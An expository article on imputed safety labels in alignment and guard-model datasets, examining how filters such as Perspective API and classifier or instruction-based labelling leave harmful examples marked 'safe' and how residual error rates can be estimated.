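# Imputed safety labels in alignment data and the risk of treating filtered data as safe

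## What an imputed safety label is

An imputed safety label marks a piece of training data as harmless based on a rule, without anyone having judged the piece itself. The most common rule is that data that passes a filter is harmless. Developers of language models use data with these labels to train the models and to train classifiers that detect harmful text. The labels take almost no effort to produce and most are probably right, but some are wrong, and no one can tell from the data alone which ones or how many.

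WildChat-4.8M, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, illustrates how such a label is assigned. The conversations came from people who agreed to share their transcripts in exchange for free access to the chatbot. OpenAI's moderation tool and Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, then scored every message and reply. A conversation counted as toxic if either program flagged any part of it, and the procedure did not require a person to read it. The public version leaves out the 1,543,476 flagged conversations and contains the other 3,199,860. The *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M* describes these as "non-toxic" and recommends this version for most uses.

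The label stays with the data when others reuse it. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) used the non-toxic part of WildChat-4.8M as source data for a model that imitates human users. They then removed conversations containing toxic strings, as well as those mentioning any of four characters from a particular video game, because one prolific user had produced so many of them. They don't report how many conversations this step removed, and a matching string doesn't prove harm, but they evidently did not consider the "non-toxic" label sufficient.

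### How alignment uses labels

A label is a value recorded with an example to show its class, such as toxic or non-toxic. Imputed labels are easy to overlook largely because a label filled in by a script looks the same as one that several people debated.

Alignment is the training that makes a language model behave as its developers want, which includes declining harmful requests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard procedure into three stages, and safety labels are used differently in each. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller, selected set of prompts and responses, so that it learns to respond in the same way. Developers use the label to decide whether to include an example in the set, but the model receives only the text. If a harmful response is wrongly labelled safe, the model is trained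 to produce it just as it is trained to produce the others.

The second stage needs preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers train a reward model on many such pairs to score the chosen responses higher. In the third stage, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) gives the quantity to maximise as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger β permits less movement.

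Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without using a reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, each measured against the starting model. Either way, training uses only the comparison, so a "chosen" response may be the safer of the two and still be unsafe, as *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) points out for the dataset PKU-SafeRLHF.

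Guard models are classifiers that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, often while a chatbot is running. Developers train them on labeled examples of both classes, so a harmful prompt labeled "safe" teaches the guard model to let similar prompts pass. Guard models can then be used to filter the next dataset. Reward models can also filter data, a use listed in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A model trained on labels may therefore go on to label new data, and its mistakes can carry over into those labels.

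### From "not flagged" to "safe"

A filter is any method for deciding which examples to remove from a dataset, such as a list of banned words, a classifier, or a language model prompted for a verdict. It applies a narrower test than whether an example is harmless. We impute a safety label when we treat an example as harmless because it passed that test.

Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, is the best-documented case. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. The service returns a score between 0 and 1, and researchers pick a cut-off, such as 0.7, and label everything below it "non-toxic". The score does not measure how severe a text is or how many people would object to it, and researchers often did not report which cut-off they chose. The service also read only the first 501 characters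 of each input, so a long text that turned abusive later could get a low score.

The property a score is meant to measure matters just as much. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. A courteous request for instructions to make a poison is not toxic in this sense. Even with a perfect detector of rudeness, it would be wrong to infer that "non-toxic" text is safe to train on.

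The same text can also get a different label after the scoring model is retrained. Jigsaw retrained its model without announcing each new version. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web, roughly 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Hartmann and colleagues put the net fall in toxic prompts at 49%. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on December 31, 2026, after which nobody can rerun it to check an old label.

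Switching tools has a similar effect. The maintainers of *sharetrawl*, a collection of shared chatbot logs, scored 1,985,426 turns with Detoxify and the same number with Llama Guard 3, a guard model. At the cut-offs they chose, Detoxify flagged 33,645 turns and Llama Guard flagged 95,373. A rule that marks every unflagged turn as safe would therefore produce 61,728 more safe labels with Detoxify than with Llama Guard, so a "safe" label depends in part on the choice of tool. The difference doesn't show that Detoxify is the worse filter, because the two tools look for different things and some of the extra flags may be false alarms.

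### How much harm a filter leaves behind

Prevalence, p, is the share of examples that are harmful before filtering. Recall, r, is the share of harmful examples that the filter catches, and the miss rate, 1 − r, is the share it misses. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless examples that the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed examples that are harmful. It does not directly describe the data that goes into training, although people often quote it as a sign of a filter's quality.

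For that one needs the residual rate, the share of harmful examples in what remains. It follows from counting. Out of N examples, pN are harmful, and the filter misses a share 1 − r of them, which leaves p(1 − r)N. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and the filter keeps a share 1 − f of those, which leaves (1 − p)(1 − f)N. Dividing the harmful examples that remain by everything that remains, N cancels:

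residual rate = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table below assumes one million examples and a false-positive rate of 2%. The first two columns of figures differ only in recall. Both use a prevalence of 7%, which is about the rate *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found among real chatbot prompts. The third column keeps the weaker filter and lowers the prevalence to 1%.

| | p = 7%, r = 90% | p = 7%, r = 60% | p = 1%, r = 60% |
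|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples at the start | 70,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful examples removed | 63,000 | 42,000 | 6,000 |
| Harmful examples kept | 7,000 | 28,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmless examples removed | 18,600 | 18,600 | 19,800 |
| Harmless examples kept | 911,400 | 911,400 | 970,200 |
| Precision | 77% | 69% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Residual rate | 0.76% | 3.0% | 0.41% |

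The filter in the last column misses four in ten harmful examples, but its output has the lowest residual rate of the three because harm was rare to begin with. When p and f are both small, the residual rate is roughly p times the miss rate, so a poor filter can still leave a low residual rate if prevalence is low. For example, a filter that removes nothing has a miss rate of 100%, but if the prevalence is 0.1%, its output is still 99.9% harmless.

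So a low residual rate is not evidence of a good filter, and a filter that scores well on test data may not have a low residual rate on data with a different prevalence. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a set of texts that was half toxic. On such a set, a filter with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would have a precision of 98% and a residual rate of 9.3%. At 7% prevalence, the same filter has a precision of 77% and a residual rate of 0.76%, as in the table's first column.

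A rate of 0.76% is a small share, but it amounts to 7,000 examples, so whether it counts as small depends on the use. Lawyers face the same problem in document searches, where they call the share of relevant documents among the unread ones the elusion rate. In one US case that the law firm Sidley describes, the rate estimated from a sample of almost 2,400 documents was 0.08%, which still implied about 530 relevant documents among some 660,000 unread ones.

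The formula's most important inputs are usually unknown. A developer who runs a filter sees only how many examples it removed. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey of methods for data in which only some members of one class carry labels, explain why this count is not enough. Few labels can mean that the class is rare, or that the labelling catches few of its members. The filter in the table's first column removes 81,600 examples in total. A filter with only 60% recall and the same false-positive rate would remove the same number if the prevalence were 10.6% instead of 7%. It would leave about 42,500 harmful examples, a residual rate of 4.6%, where the first filter left 7,000. The developer cannot tell these two cases apart unless someone judges a sample of the examples, including some that passed.

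### Missing, imputed and wrong labels

As long as a label is missing, the data don't show what it should be. Bekker and Davis give the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed and usually leave out the ones a patient doesn't have. If a record has no entry for diabetes, the patient may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor.

A label is imputed when someone fills in a missing value by rule, for instance by entering "no diabetes" for every patient without a diagnosis. Database researchers call this the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the record omits as false. Bekker and Davis write that the assumption "obviously does not hold" but that people often make it anyway because it lets them use standard methods. Calling unflagged conversations non-toxic makes the same assumption, but a toxicity filter also flags harmless text, whereas every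 positive label is correct in the setting Bekker and Davis survey.

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019), which presents a method for finding errors in datasets, distinguishes an example's observed label, which may be mistaken, from its true label, which nobody sees. An observed label, wherever it came from, is wrong when it differs from the true one, and label noise is the presence of such differences in a dataset. The miss rate is the probability that a truly harmful example has the observed label "harmless", and the residual rate is the probability that an example with the observed label "harmless" is truly harmful. The two rates are easy to confuse, but in the table's last column they differ by a factor of almost a hundred.

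Whether a label is imputed is thus separate from whether it is wrong. Even a careful annotator can assign a wrong label, and 911,400 of the 918,400 imputed labels in the table's first column, or 99.2%, are right. The imputed labels are also informative, because passing that filter lowers the chance that an example is harmful from 7% to 0.76%. But an imputed label is not based on any check of the particular example it belongs to.

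This would matter less if the errors were random. Northcutt and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the chance of an error depends only on an example's true class and not on its content, but this looks doubtful for safety filters. Bekker and Davis describe a more plausible pattern, in which members of a class are less likely to be labeled the more they resemble non-members, just as diseases with few symptoms are harder to diagnose. A filter that errs this way would catch a slur but pass a politely worded harmful request, so the harmful examples that remain would disproportionately be those that look harmless.

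Repetition can concentrate the errors further. For *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) removed 330,778 exact duplicates from the 3,199,860 "non-toxic" WildChat conversations. A classifier with fixed settings gives identical text the same score, so if it misses a toxic conversation, it also misses every exact copy.

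## How often alignment datasets use imputed labels

Nobody appears to have published a count of alignment datasets by labeling method. Papers that describe how individual datasets were labeled suggest that imputed labels are normal in large training sets for guard models, where people label a sample or the test data, and rules and other models label the rest.

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a census. It reviews 144 open text datasets on language-model safety, published between June 2018 and December 2024, and records 23 pieces of information about each, including whether people, machines or both created the entries and whether the entries were new or came from older datasets. None of the 23 fields covers how the entries got their labels.

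Of the 102 reviewed datasets published since 2023, 21 consisted entirely of prompts or questions that language models had generated. And 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their entries from older ones, so a wrong label in an old dataset can easily end up in a new one. But 112 of the 144 datasets were for evaluation only, so the review covers little of the data that developers train on.

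A full count would also have to include labels that a classifier or a prompted language model assigned, since these too are imputed if no person has judged the example.

### Labels from a classifier

*WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) separately documents the parts of the training data for WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI. The training set, WildGuardTrain, has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts on their own and 37,976 are prompts with a response. Only 1,888 of the prompts came from real users, through WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The OpenAI Moderation API, a publicly available classifier, labeled 944 of these harmful and 944 benign.

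Tests in the same paper give grounds for doubting those labels. Rao and colleagues ran the API on ToxicChat, which also consists of real users' prompts, and it got an F1 score of 25.4 out of 100, while WildGuard scored 70.8. The API reached 79.0 on a test set that OpenAI built, so its low score on ToxicChat may partly reflect a different definition of harm. Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, both false alarms and missed harmful prompts lower it, so the score alone doesn't show how many harmful prompts the API missed.

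When the developers trained WildGuard without the real users' prompts, its F1 score on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points, although those prompts make up only about 2% of the training set. The prompts may have helped because the API's labels were good enough to learn from, or mainly because they gave the model examples of how real users write. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it removed the prompts and their labels together.

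Some developers have used classifiers more selectively. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) presents a dataset covering five kinds of unsafe chatbot reply. Classifiers helped label two of them, unqualified medical advice and agreement with toxic statements, because these replies follow patterns that a classifier can learn. The developers found few such patterns in the other three, which include biased opinions and replies that ignore a risk to the user, so people labeled all of that data. People also checked 200 of the automatic labels, and accuracy was above 92% in every category the paper reports.

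A classifier can also decide which examples people see. *AICompanionBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge the safety of conversations with AI companions, started with 43,851 conversations. Three models classified all of them, and only the 8,666 that at least two models had flagged went on to three more models. People then reviewed some of those. This is a sensible way to find unsafe conversations without having people review every one. But the other 35,185 conversations, 80% of the total, were known only to have been flagged by fewer than two models, so anyone who used them as safe data would be imputing the label.

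### Labels from an instruction

Developers who generate their data can choose the label before the text exists. For example, they can ask a model for a harmful request and label whatever it produces "harmful". *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey of artificial medical text, calls this the "label-first" direction. The label records what the developers asked for, so it is correct only if the model produced what they asked for.

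Most of WildGuardTrain began as prompts that GPT-4 wrote to fit a chosen class. For the harmful class, Rao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a detailed risk topic and asked for requests that a language model should refuse. For the benign class, they asked for requests that only look harmful, such as a question about how to "fire away" in a debate. They then disguised many prompts from both classes, each with two to seven tricks that real users had tried on chatbots. Each disguised prompt kept the class of the original prompt.

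To get both compliant responses and refusals, the developers sent the prompts to a set of language models with one of two sentences added at the end. One read "This request is nuanced but not harmful, so please comply". The other described the request as potentially harmful and asked for a refusal. Models don't always follow such instructions, so GPT-4 then labelled each item for whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal. If these labels didn't match the intended ones, the developers moved the item to another category. The final labels in this part of the dataset therefore depend on GPT-4's labelling, with the instruction as a starting point.

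Another 3,501 items did not go through that step. WildGuard's developers had noticed that an early classifier misread certain responses, such as those that open with a warning and then help anyway. They had GPT-4 write more such responses, along with matching refusals, and labeled each one as what GPT-4 had been asked to write. These items were designed to be hard to classify, and a model asked for a partial refusal can easily write a full one, so checking the labels would have been more useful here than almost anywhere else in the dataset.

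Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen the prompts and outputs of its chatbot Claude, on the same principle. The method, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content written in ordinary language. On chemical weapons, for example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. The developers had a model without safety training write queries for every category, then a harmful and a harmless output for each query. They then expanded the data by translating it, paraphrasing it and adding jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Because these changes are meant to preserve the meaning, each new version keeps the original's label.

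After the first round of generation, a prompted language model removed accidental refusals, which would teach the classifier to block harmless text if they were labelled "harmful". This filter would not catch outputs that were supposed to be harmless but contained dangerous detail. Sharma and colleagues describe no separate check for that error, though they say they left out some details of the method for security reasons.

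The output classifier has to stop a harmful answer midway, so the developers trained it to predict the complete output's label at every token. The first few words of a harmful answer are therefore labeled "harmful", even if they are only a polite opening. This is deliberate, because the classifier has to learn to predict harm before it appears, but it also repeats a single wrong label at every token of the output.

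*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open guard model from Astroware, applies Anthropic's approach on a larger scale. Its dataset has 1,259,451 prompts, more than 14 times as many items as WildGuardTrain, and its constitution has 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated a benign counterpart with the same topic and alarming vocabulary but a different intent. For example, a harmful question about malware might come from an attacker, and its benign counterpart from someone defending a network.

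The pairing is meant to stop a guard model from relying on alarming words. It also makes the labels easier to get wrong, because the two prompts in a pair differ only in intent, and a small slip in the writing can give a prompt the wrong intent for its label. The developers evidently knew this, since their quality controls include a check on the direction of intent, and they repeatedly regenerated and audited the data.

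HaloGuard's developers also reviewed the prompts labeled harmful that the model had apparently missed on seven public benchmarks, and concluded that most were harmless and mislabeled. They may be right, since test sets contain label noise too. But developers reviewing their own model's failures have an interest in that conclusion, and it would be more convincing if judges who had not seen the model's answers had reached it.

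Preference pairs can also get their labels from an instruction. The Gretel Synthetic Safety Alignment dataset gives one safe and one unsafe response to each prompt, and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) turned the dataset's 1,183 test examples into preference pairs by marking the safe response as preferred. These pairs are used to test reward models, so if a response labeled safe was actually worse than the other, a reward model that correctly scored it lower would be marked wrong.

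### Labels from the source

Sometimes data is labeled "safe" only because of where it came from. Sharma and colleagues added a pool of harmless material to their classifiers' training data to keep the classifiers from blocking ordinary questions. They collected this material from outside contractors and did not use conversations from Anthropic's customers.

The assumption is fairly sound for this purpose, because the classifiers detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone would include in a set of everyday questions. Harmful examples would therefore be rare in the pool even without a filter. The same pool would be a weaker source of "safe" examples for a classifier of insults or bad medical advice, since both turn up in ordinary conversation.

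Researchers also treat filtered data as safe when they test methods for finding harmful training data. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used 41,573 conversations from UltraChat 200k, a heavily filtered set of synthetic chats, as benign data. The researchers added 97 unsafe examples in one experiment and 65 in another, then measured how many their method could find. Only the added examples counted as unsafe, so if the method found a harmful conversation that was already in UltraChat, it would count as a false alarm.

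Their procedure included a partial check. Llama Guard 3 screened the whole training set and flagged well under 200 examples, which people then judged. That is less than 0.5% of the data, which supports the assumption that UltraChat is mostly harmless. But a true rate of 0.2% would still mean about 83 harmful conversations, more than the 65 unsafe examples planted in one experiment and not far below the 97 in the other. Because people reviewed only the flagged examples, they could correct false alarms but not find harmful conversations that Llama Guard had missed.

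A label may also have been given to a whole conversation and then applied to a single reply from it. HarmfulQA, a set of conversations on harmful topics, pairs each question with a "blue" conversation, treated as safe, and a "red" one, treated as unsafe. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) needed single responses for *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, so they kept only the first reply from each conversation. They used the red reply as the harmful response and the blue reply as its correction. A guard model, Granite Guardian, then labelled the data by type of harm.

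In the printed example, the user only asks for help with a psychology question. The blue reply offers help, while the red one immediately brings up manipulating people. The labels fit here, but the harm in a red conversation may not appear until several turns after the first reply. In that case, the first reply is labeled "harmful" even though it is as harmless as its correction.

Two widely used fine-tuning datasets give some idea of how far one can trust a source. Tulu-3-SFT-Mix has about 940,000 examples and SmolTalk about 1.1 million, and their developers selected the contents carefully. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) ran Llama Guard 2 on both datasets. It classified 97% of Tulu and 99% of SmolTalk as safe, which leaves roughly 28,000 examples in Tulu and 11,000 in SmolTalk that it did not.

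The true number of harmful examples could be higher or lower than those figures. The automatic tagging failed on up to 3% of samples, so some of the remainder may have no safety tag. Tulu also includes prompts that OpenAI's GPT-4o generated to fill gaps in its safety data, and a guard model might flag a dangerous question even if the response refuses it. But Llama Guard 2 also misses some harmful prompts. In tests by Rao and colleagues, it had an F1 score of 70.9 on harmful prompts overall and only 46.1 on the disguised ones.

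Djuhera and colleagues also found that the safety tags had almost no correlation with their measures of quality, such as how clear the prompt was or how well the response answered it. This result matters more for the source rule because it means that a dataset carefully selected for quality still needs a safety check.

### When human labels have to be stretched

Aegis 2.0, a guard-model dataset from NVIDIA, relies on human annotators much more than WildGuardTrain does. Twelve annotators worked on its 34,248 items, and at least three judged each one (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, *AEGIS2.0*, 2025). About half the items are prompts alone, and half are prompts with a response. However, the annotators judged each dialogue as a whole, and a guard model needs separate labels for the prompt and the response.

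The developers filled that gap with a rule. They gave each prompt the majority verdict on its dialogue. If the verdict was "safe", they also labeled the response safe. This inference is sound as long as the verdict is right, because a safe dialogue can't contain an unsafe response. If the verdict was "unsafe", the prompt alone might have been at fault and the response might have been a proper refusal, so three language models voted on the response.

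Guard models judged responses substantially better when trained on response labels chosen by a vote of language models than when trained on labels copied from the human verdict on the dialogue. An imputed label can evidently be better than a human one if the human was answering a different question.

One dataset's labels can shape another's through the choice of voting models. Ghosh and colleagues chose the three models and their prompts by how closely the models' verdicts matched WildGuard's, because using WildGuard directly would have caused licensing problems. WildGuard had learned mostly from GPT-4's labels, so some of GPT-4's mistakes may have reached Aegis 2.0 through WildGuard and then through the models chosen to match it.

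Aegis 2.0 also contains 5,200 refusals that a language model was instructed to write, which make up 30% of its responses. Based on the published totals, people appear not to have judged these. The annotators made 86,736 judgements, enough to give three each to at most 28,912 of the 34,248 items. At least 5,336 items therefore have fewer than three judgements, which is close to the number of refusals the model wrote.

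Annotators for Aegis 2.0 could mark an ambiguous item "Needs Caution", an option meant to keep uncertain content from being classed as unsafe unnecessarily. Developers training a guard model with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels must choose how to count these items. A cautious developer can count them as unsafe, and a permissive one can count them as safe. In the permissive case, the model is trained on "safe" labels that the annotators didn't give.

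*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, discards items whose labels are in doubt. Five language models compare each item with a written safety rule, and the item stays only if at least four of them agree. This avoids labeling uncertain items "safe", but it also removes the hardest items, so a guard model may score better on the benchmark than it would on ordinary traffic. Agreement among the models is also weaker evidence that a label is correct if they have learned to make the same mistakes.

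### The WildGuard audit

Of all these labels, WildGuardTrain's have the most informative check. Rao and colleagues collected human judgements on a sample of 500 items that GPT-4 had labelled. GPT-4's labels matched the human vote on 92% of items for prompt harmfulness, 82% for response harmfulness, and 95% for whether the response was a refusal. They took this as confirmation that the labels were high quality.

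That seems right for refusals but too favorable for harmful responses, where GPT-4 and the human vote disagreed on 90 of the 500 items. The 82% agreement rate has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. If the same rate held across the 35,642 prompts with responses in this part of the dataset, people would disagree with about 6,400 of the response labels.

Not every dispute is a mistake by GPT-4, because some of the 90 items probably have no clear answer. Three people independently judged each item in WildGuard's test set. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.72 for refusals, 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses. GPT-4 also disagreed with people most about harmful responses.

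The audit also doesn't give the residual rate, because its agreement rate doesn't distinguish harmful responses labelled harmless from harmless ones labelled harmful. The "harmless" class would contain a good deal of harmful text if most of the 90 disagreements were of the first kind, but very little if most were of the second. The developers had the data to separate the two but published only the combined figure.

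The developers wrote that filtering and auditing were "not needed" for 14,880 items, 17% of the dataset. Most of these, 9,491, were prompts that people had written for earlier safety datasets. The others were the 3,501 items with difficult responses and the 1,888 prompts from real users. The exemption is hardest to defend for the real users' prompts, because their labels came from a tool that did badly on similar text in the developers' own tests. People could have checked whether those labels were sound by judging fifty or a hundred of the prompts themselves.

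How annotators are asked to check labels can matter as much as how many they check. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) reports that people checked automatic labels for 200 scenarios in a dataset of moral dilemmas, and over 98% of the labels passed. The labels record which value an answer reflects, which may be easier to judge than whether a text is harmful. The annotators were also shown each label and asked whether it was correct. People tend to accept a proposed answer when they see one, so this figure is likely to be higher than one from people who judge without seeing the label.

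### The datasets compared

For each dataset, the table gives the labeling rule, the share of labels that depends on it, and the check that the dataset's developers or users described. WildGuardTrain has three rows because its parts differ. The table omits the 11% of WildGuardTrain that consists of prompts from earlier safety datasets.

| Dataset | Rule | Labels the rule sets | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
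| WildGuardTrain, generated items (Rao and colleagues) | GPT-4 labels text written to instruction | 71,879 of 86,759 items (83%) | People judged 500 items and agreed with 92%, 82% and 95% of labels |
| WildGuardTrain, difficult responses | Text keeps the label in the instruction | 3,501 items (4%) | Exempt |
| WildGuardTrain, real users' prompts | OpenAI Moderation API | 1,888 items (2%) | Exempt |
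| Constitutional Classifiers data (Sharma and colleagues) | Text keeps the label in the instruction; contractors' data is harmless | All | A model removes accidental refusals |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | Text keeps the label in the instruction | All 1,259,451 prompts | Automatic quality controls and repeated audits |
| Aegis 2.0, responses (Ghosh and colleagues) | "Safe" carries over from the dialogue; otherwise three models vote | All 17,368 responses, including 5,200 written refusals | People audited 10–15% of each batch of dialogue labels |
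| UltraChat sample (Pan and colleagues) | The source is benign | All 41,573 conversations | Llama Guard 3 screened everything; people judged fewer than 200 flagged items |
| HarmfulQA, as reused (Campbell and colleagues) | First reply of a "blue" conversation is safe | All "safe" replies | A guard model labelled types of harm |
| *On the Safety of Conversational Models* | Classifiers help to label the data | Two of five unsafe categories | People judged 200 samples; accuracy above 92% |
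| *BabelSafe* | At least four of five models agree | All | Items with less agreement are dropped |
| Moral dilemmas (*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*) | Labels generated automatically | All | People confirmed over 98% of labels in 200 scenarios |

These datasets are not a random sample, so the table can't give a percentage for the whole field. Developers who describe their labelling in detail may also be more careful than those who don't. Still, the largest dataset is one of those that depend entirely on rules, and Aegis 2.0, which has the most human labels, used rules for every response.

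Only three of the datasets come with a figure for how often people agreed with the imputed labels, each based on 200 to 500 examples. All three figures count harmful text labelled safe and safe text labelled harmful together, so none gives a miss rate.

### What a recent model report discloses

Companies that train general-purpose models filter far more text than the makers of these datasets do. Reflection, for example, trained its open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), automated filters removed sexual and similar material and sensitive personal information from the training text. The report's description of these filters gives no recall or miss rate. Reflection says future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which suggests that Beam's filters were fairly general.

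The omission is striking because the same report gives detailed figures for quality filters. Reflection tested its web-page quality classifier on documents held out of training and on a small, hand-picked set of difficult ones. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.949 on the held-out documents and 0.913 on the difficult ones. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one. A similar test of the harm filters would have needed a few hundred human-labeled documents.

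Beam's safety training also uses an imputed label. A model wrote several candidate answers to each request, along with its reasoning, and a language model acting as judge discarded those that complied with harmful requests or refused benign ones. Another model rewrote the reasoning for the remaining answers, which then went into the fine-tuning data as examples of good behaviour. Reflection doesn't report how often this judge agreed with people. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of that data, but they were the ones meant to teach the model when to refuse, so any answer the judge wrongly passed would directly teach it to comply with a harmful request or refuse a benign one.

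## Three views on treating filtered data as safe

Few developers who rely on imputed labels would claim that every label is correct, but researchers disagree about whether the filtered data is safe to train on. Some consider it safe enough. Others want the error rate measured before anyone relies on the labels. A third group argues that even perfect labels on single examples can't show that a dataset is safe.

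### Filtered data is safe enough

Hardly anyone defends this view as a general thesis. It usually appears in a sentence or two of a methods section, as the reason for a design choice, so the strongest argument for it has to be pieced together from several papers.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered 600 billion tokens of web text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 30 million hours, or about 15,000 working years, to read it all once. Labeling that much text by hand is impractical, so the alternatives to imputed labels are no labels or far less data.

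Human judgement takes a lot of work even for small datasets. Lin and colleagues annotated ToxicChat themselves instead of using crowdworkers, because the prompts were sensitive and might still contain personal information. They accepted a very low Perspective score as proof that a prompt was harmless, which saved about 60% of the work. Sparing annotators from harmful material is a weaker argument for this filter than for one that replaces human readers altogether. This filter set aside the prompts that were probably harmless, so people still read nearly all the toxic ones.

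The filter also seemed to miss few toxic prompts. In a trial where people judged every prompt, it would have missed one of 48 toxic prompts, which Lin and colleagues called acceptable. At ToxicChat's prevalence of about 7%, that miss rate would mean that roughly one in every 400 prompts set aside was toxic.

Training may then dilute the errors that remain. Suppose a dataset contains 100 very similar harmful prompts, and ten of them have the wrong label by chance. Ninety examples push the model towards "harmful" and ten push it the other way, so it learns the right answer. More generally, let η be the true probability that a text of some kind is harmful, and let a share ρ of all labels flip at random. The share labelled harmful is then

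η(1 − 2ρ) + ρ

If ρ is below one half, this exceeds one half exactly when η does. The majority label therefore stays correct, and more data makes the majority easier to identify.

WildGuard is consistent with this view. Rao and colleagues trained it mostly on GPT-4's labels, yet it beat GPT-4 by up to 3.9% at recognising disguised harmful prompts, so it can't simply have copied GPT-4's mistakes. It had an advantage, though, because some of the test prompts came from the same generation process as its training data.

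Filtering is also rarely the only safeguard. Maini and colleagues scored text with two classifiers and kept the higher score, so a harmful text got through only if both scored it too low. If one classifier misses 30% of harmful text and the other 20%, and their misses are independent, the pair misses 6%. They also had a model rewrite flagged text with added context, so useful information could still be kept after a false alarm, and they trained their model on examples of refusals. They concede that simpler filters, such as profanity checkers, can't capture subtle harm, but claim that the whole set of measures makes a model much safer.

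*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) adds that filtering can work "cheaply and without perfect labels" and becomes more effective with scale. The filtering was meant to keep a model from acquiring certain capabilities, and a few missed passages may matter little for that because they are unlikely to teach a whole subject. A few harmful answers could still do harm in a small fine-tuning set, where the model learns to imitate each one.

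### Imputed labels must be measured

The averaging argument assumes that errors are random, but a filter's errors are systematic. Suppose a filter catches only 30 of every 100 harmful requests that use polite language. A developer who uses its outputs as labels gets 30 of these requests marked "harmful" and 70 marked "harmless", and a guard model trained on them learns to treat polite requests as harmless. Ten times as much data gives 300 and 700, which reinforces the same error.

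If a filter misses some harmful text but raises no false alarms, the share of texts of kind x that it labels harmful is r(x)·η(x), where r(x) is its recall on those texts and η(x) is the share that are actually harmful. When r(x) is below one half, most texts of that kind will be labelled "harmless", even if all of them are harmful. This can happen even when overall recall is high. If polite requests make up a tenth of all harmful text, a filter can catch only 30% of them and about 97% of other harmful text, and still have an overall recall of 90%.

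Combining classifiers helps less if they share a weakness. In the example of two classifiers that miss 30% and 20%, the pair would miss 20% instead of 6% if the first also missed every text that the second missed. Maini and colleagues' classifiers had a good deal in common, since one learned from GPT-4o-mini's scores and the other followed the same scoring instructions as GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the test data, so harm it failed to detect could not count as a miss.

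Studies of working systems support the suspicion that misses cluster. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for automated moderators, found that several guard models missed more harm outside the categories their documentation covers. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that 84% of the posts flagged on the social network Bluesky were unsafe, but moderation had caught only 6 of the 27 unsafe posts in a random sample. All 17 unsafe posts of the kinds that human moderators handle had gone unlabelled, probably because moderators mostly see what users report. With only 27 posts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 42%, so moderation probably missed most unsafe posts even though most of the posts it flagged were unsafe.

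Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* that a model may become harmful if it is fine-tuned on unsafe conversations that annotators or a rule marked as safe, so developers need to know how far to trust the labels. Using an algorithm that looks for label errors, they estimate an average error rate of 6.16% across 11 safety datasets.

They also propose a single score for a dataset's credibility. It starts from a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that an example of each true class receives each label. With perfect labels, this is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Credibility falls as the matrix moves away from that. If the error rates are the same for every text within a class, the score for two classes reduces to

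credibility = 1 − √[(m² + f²) / 2]

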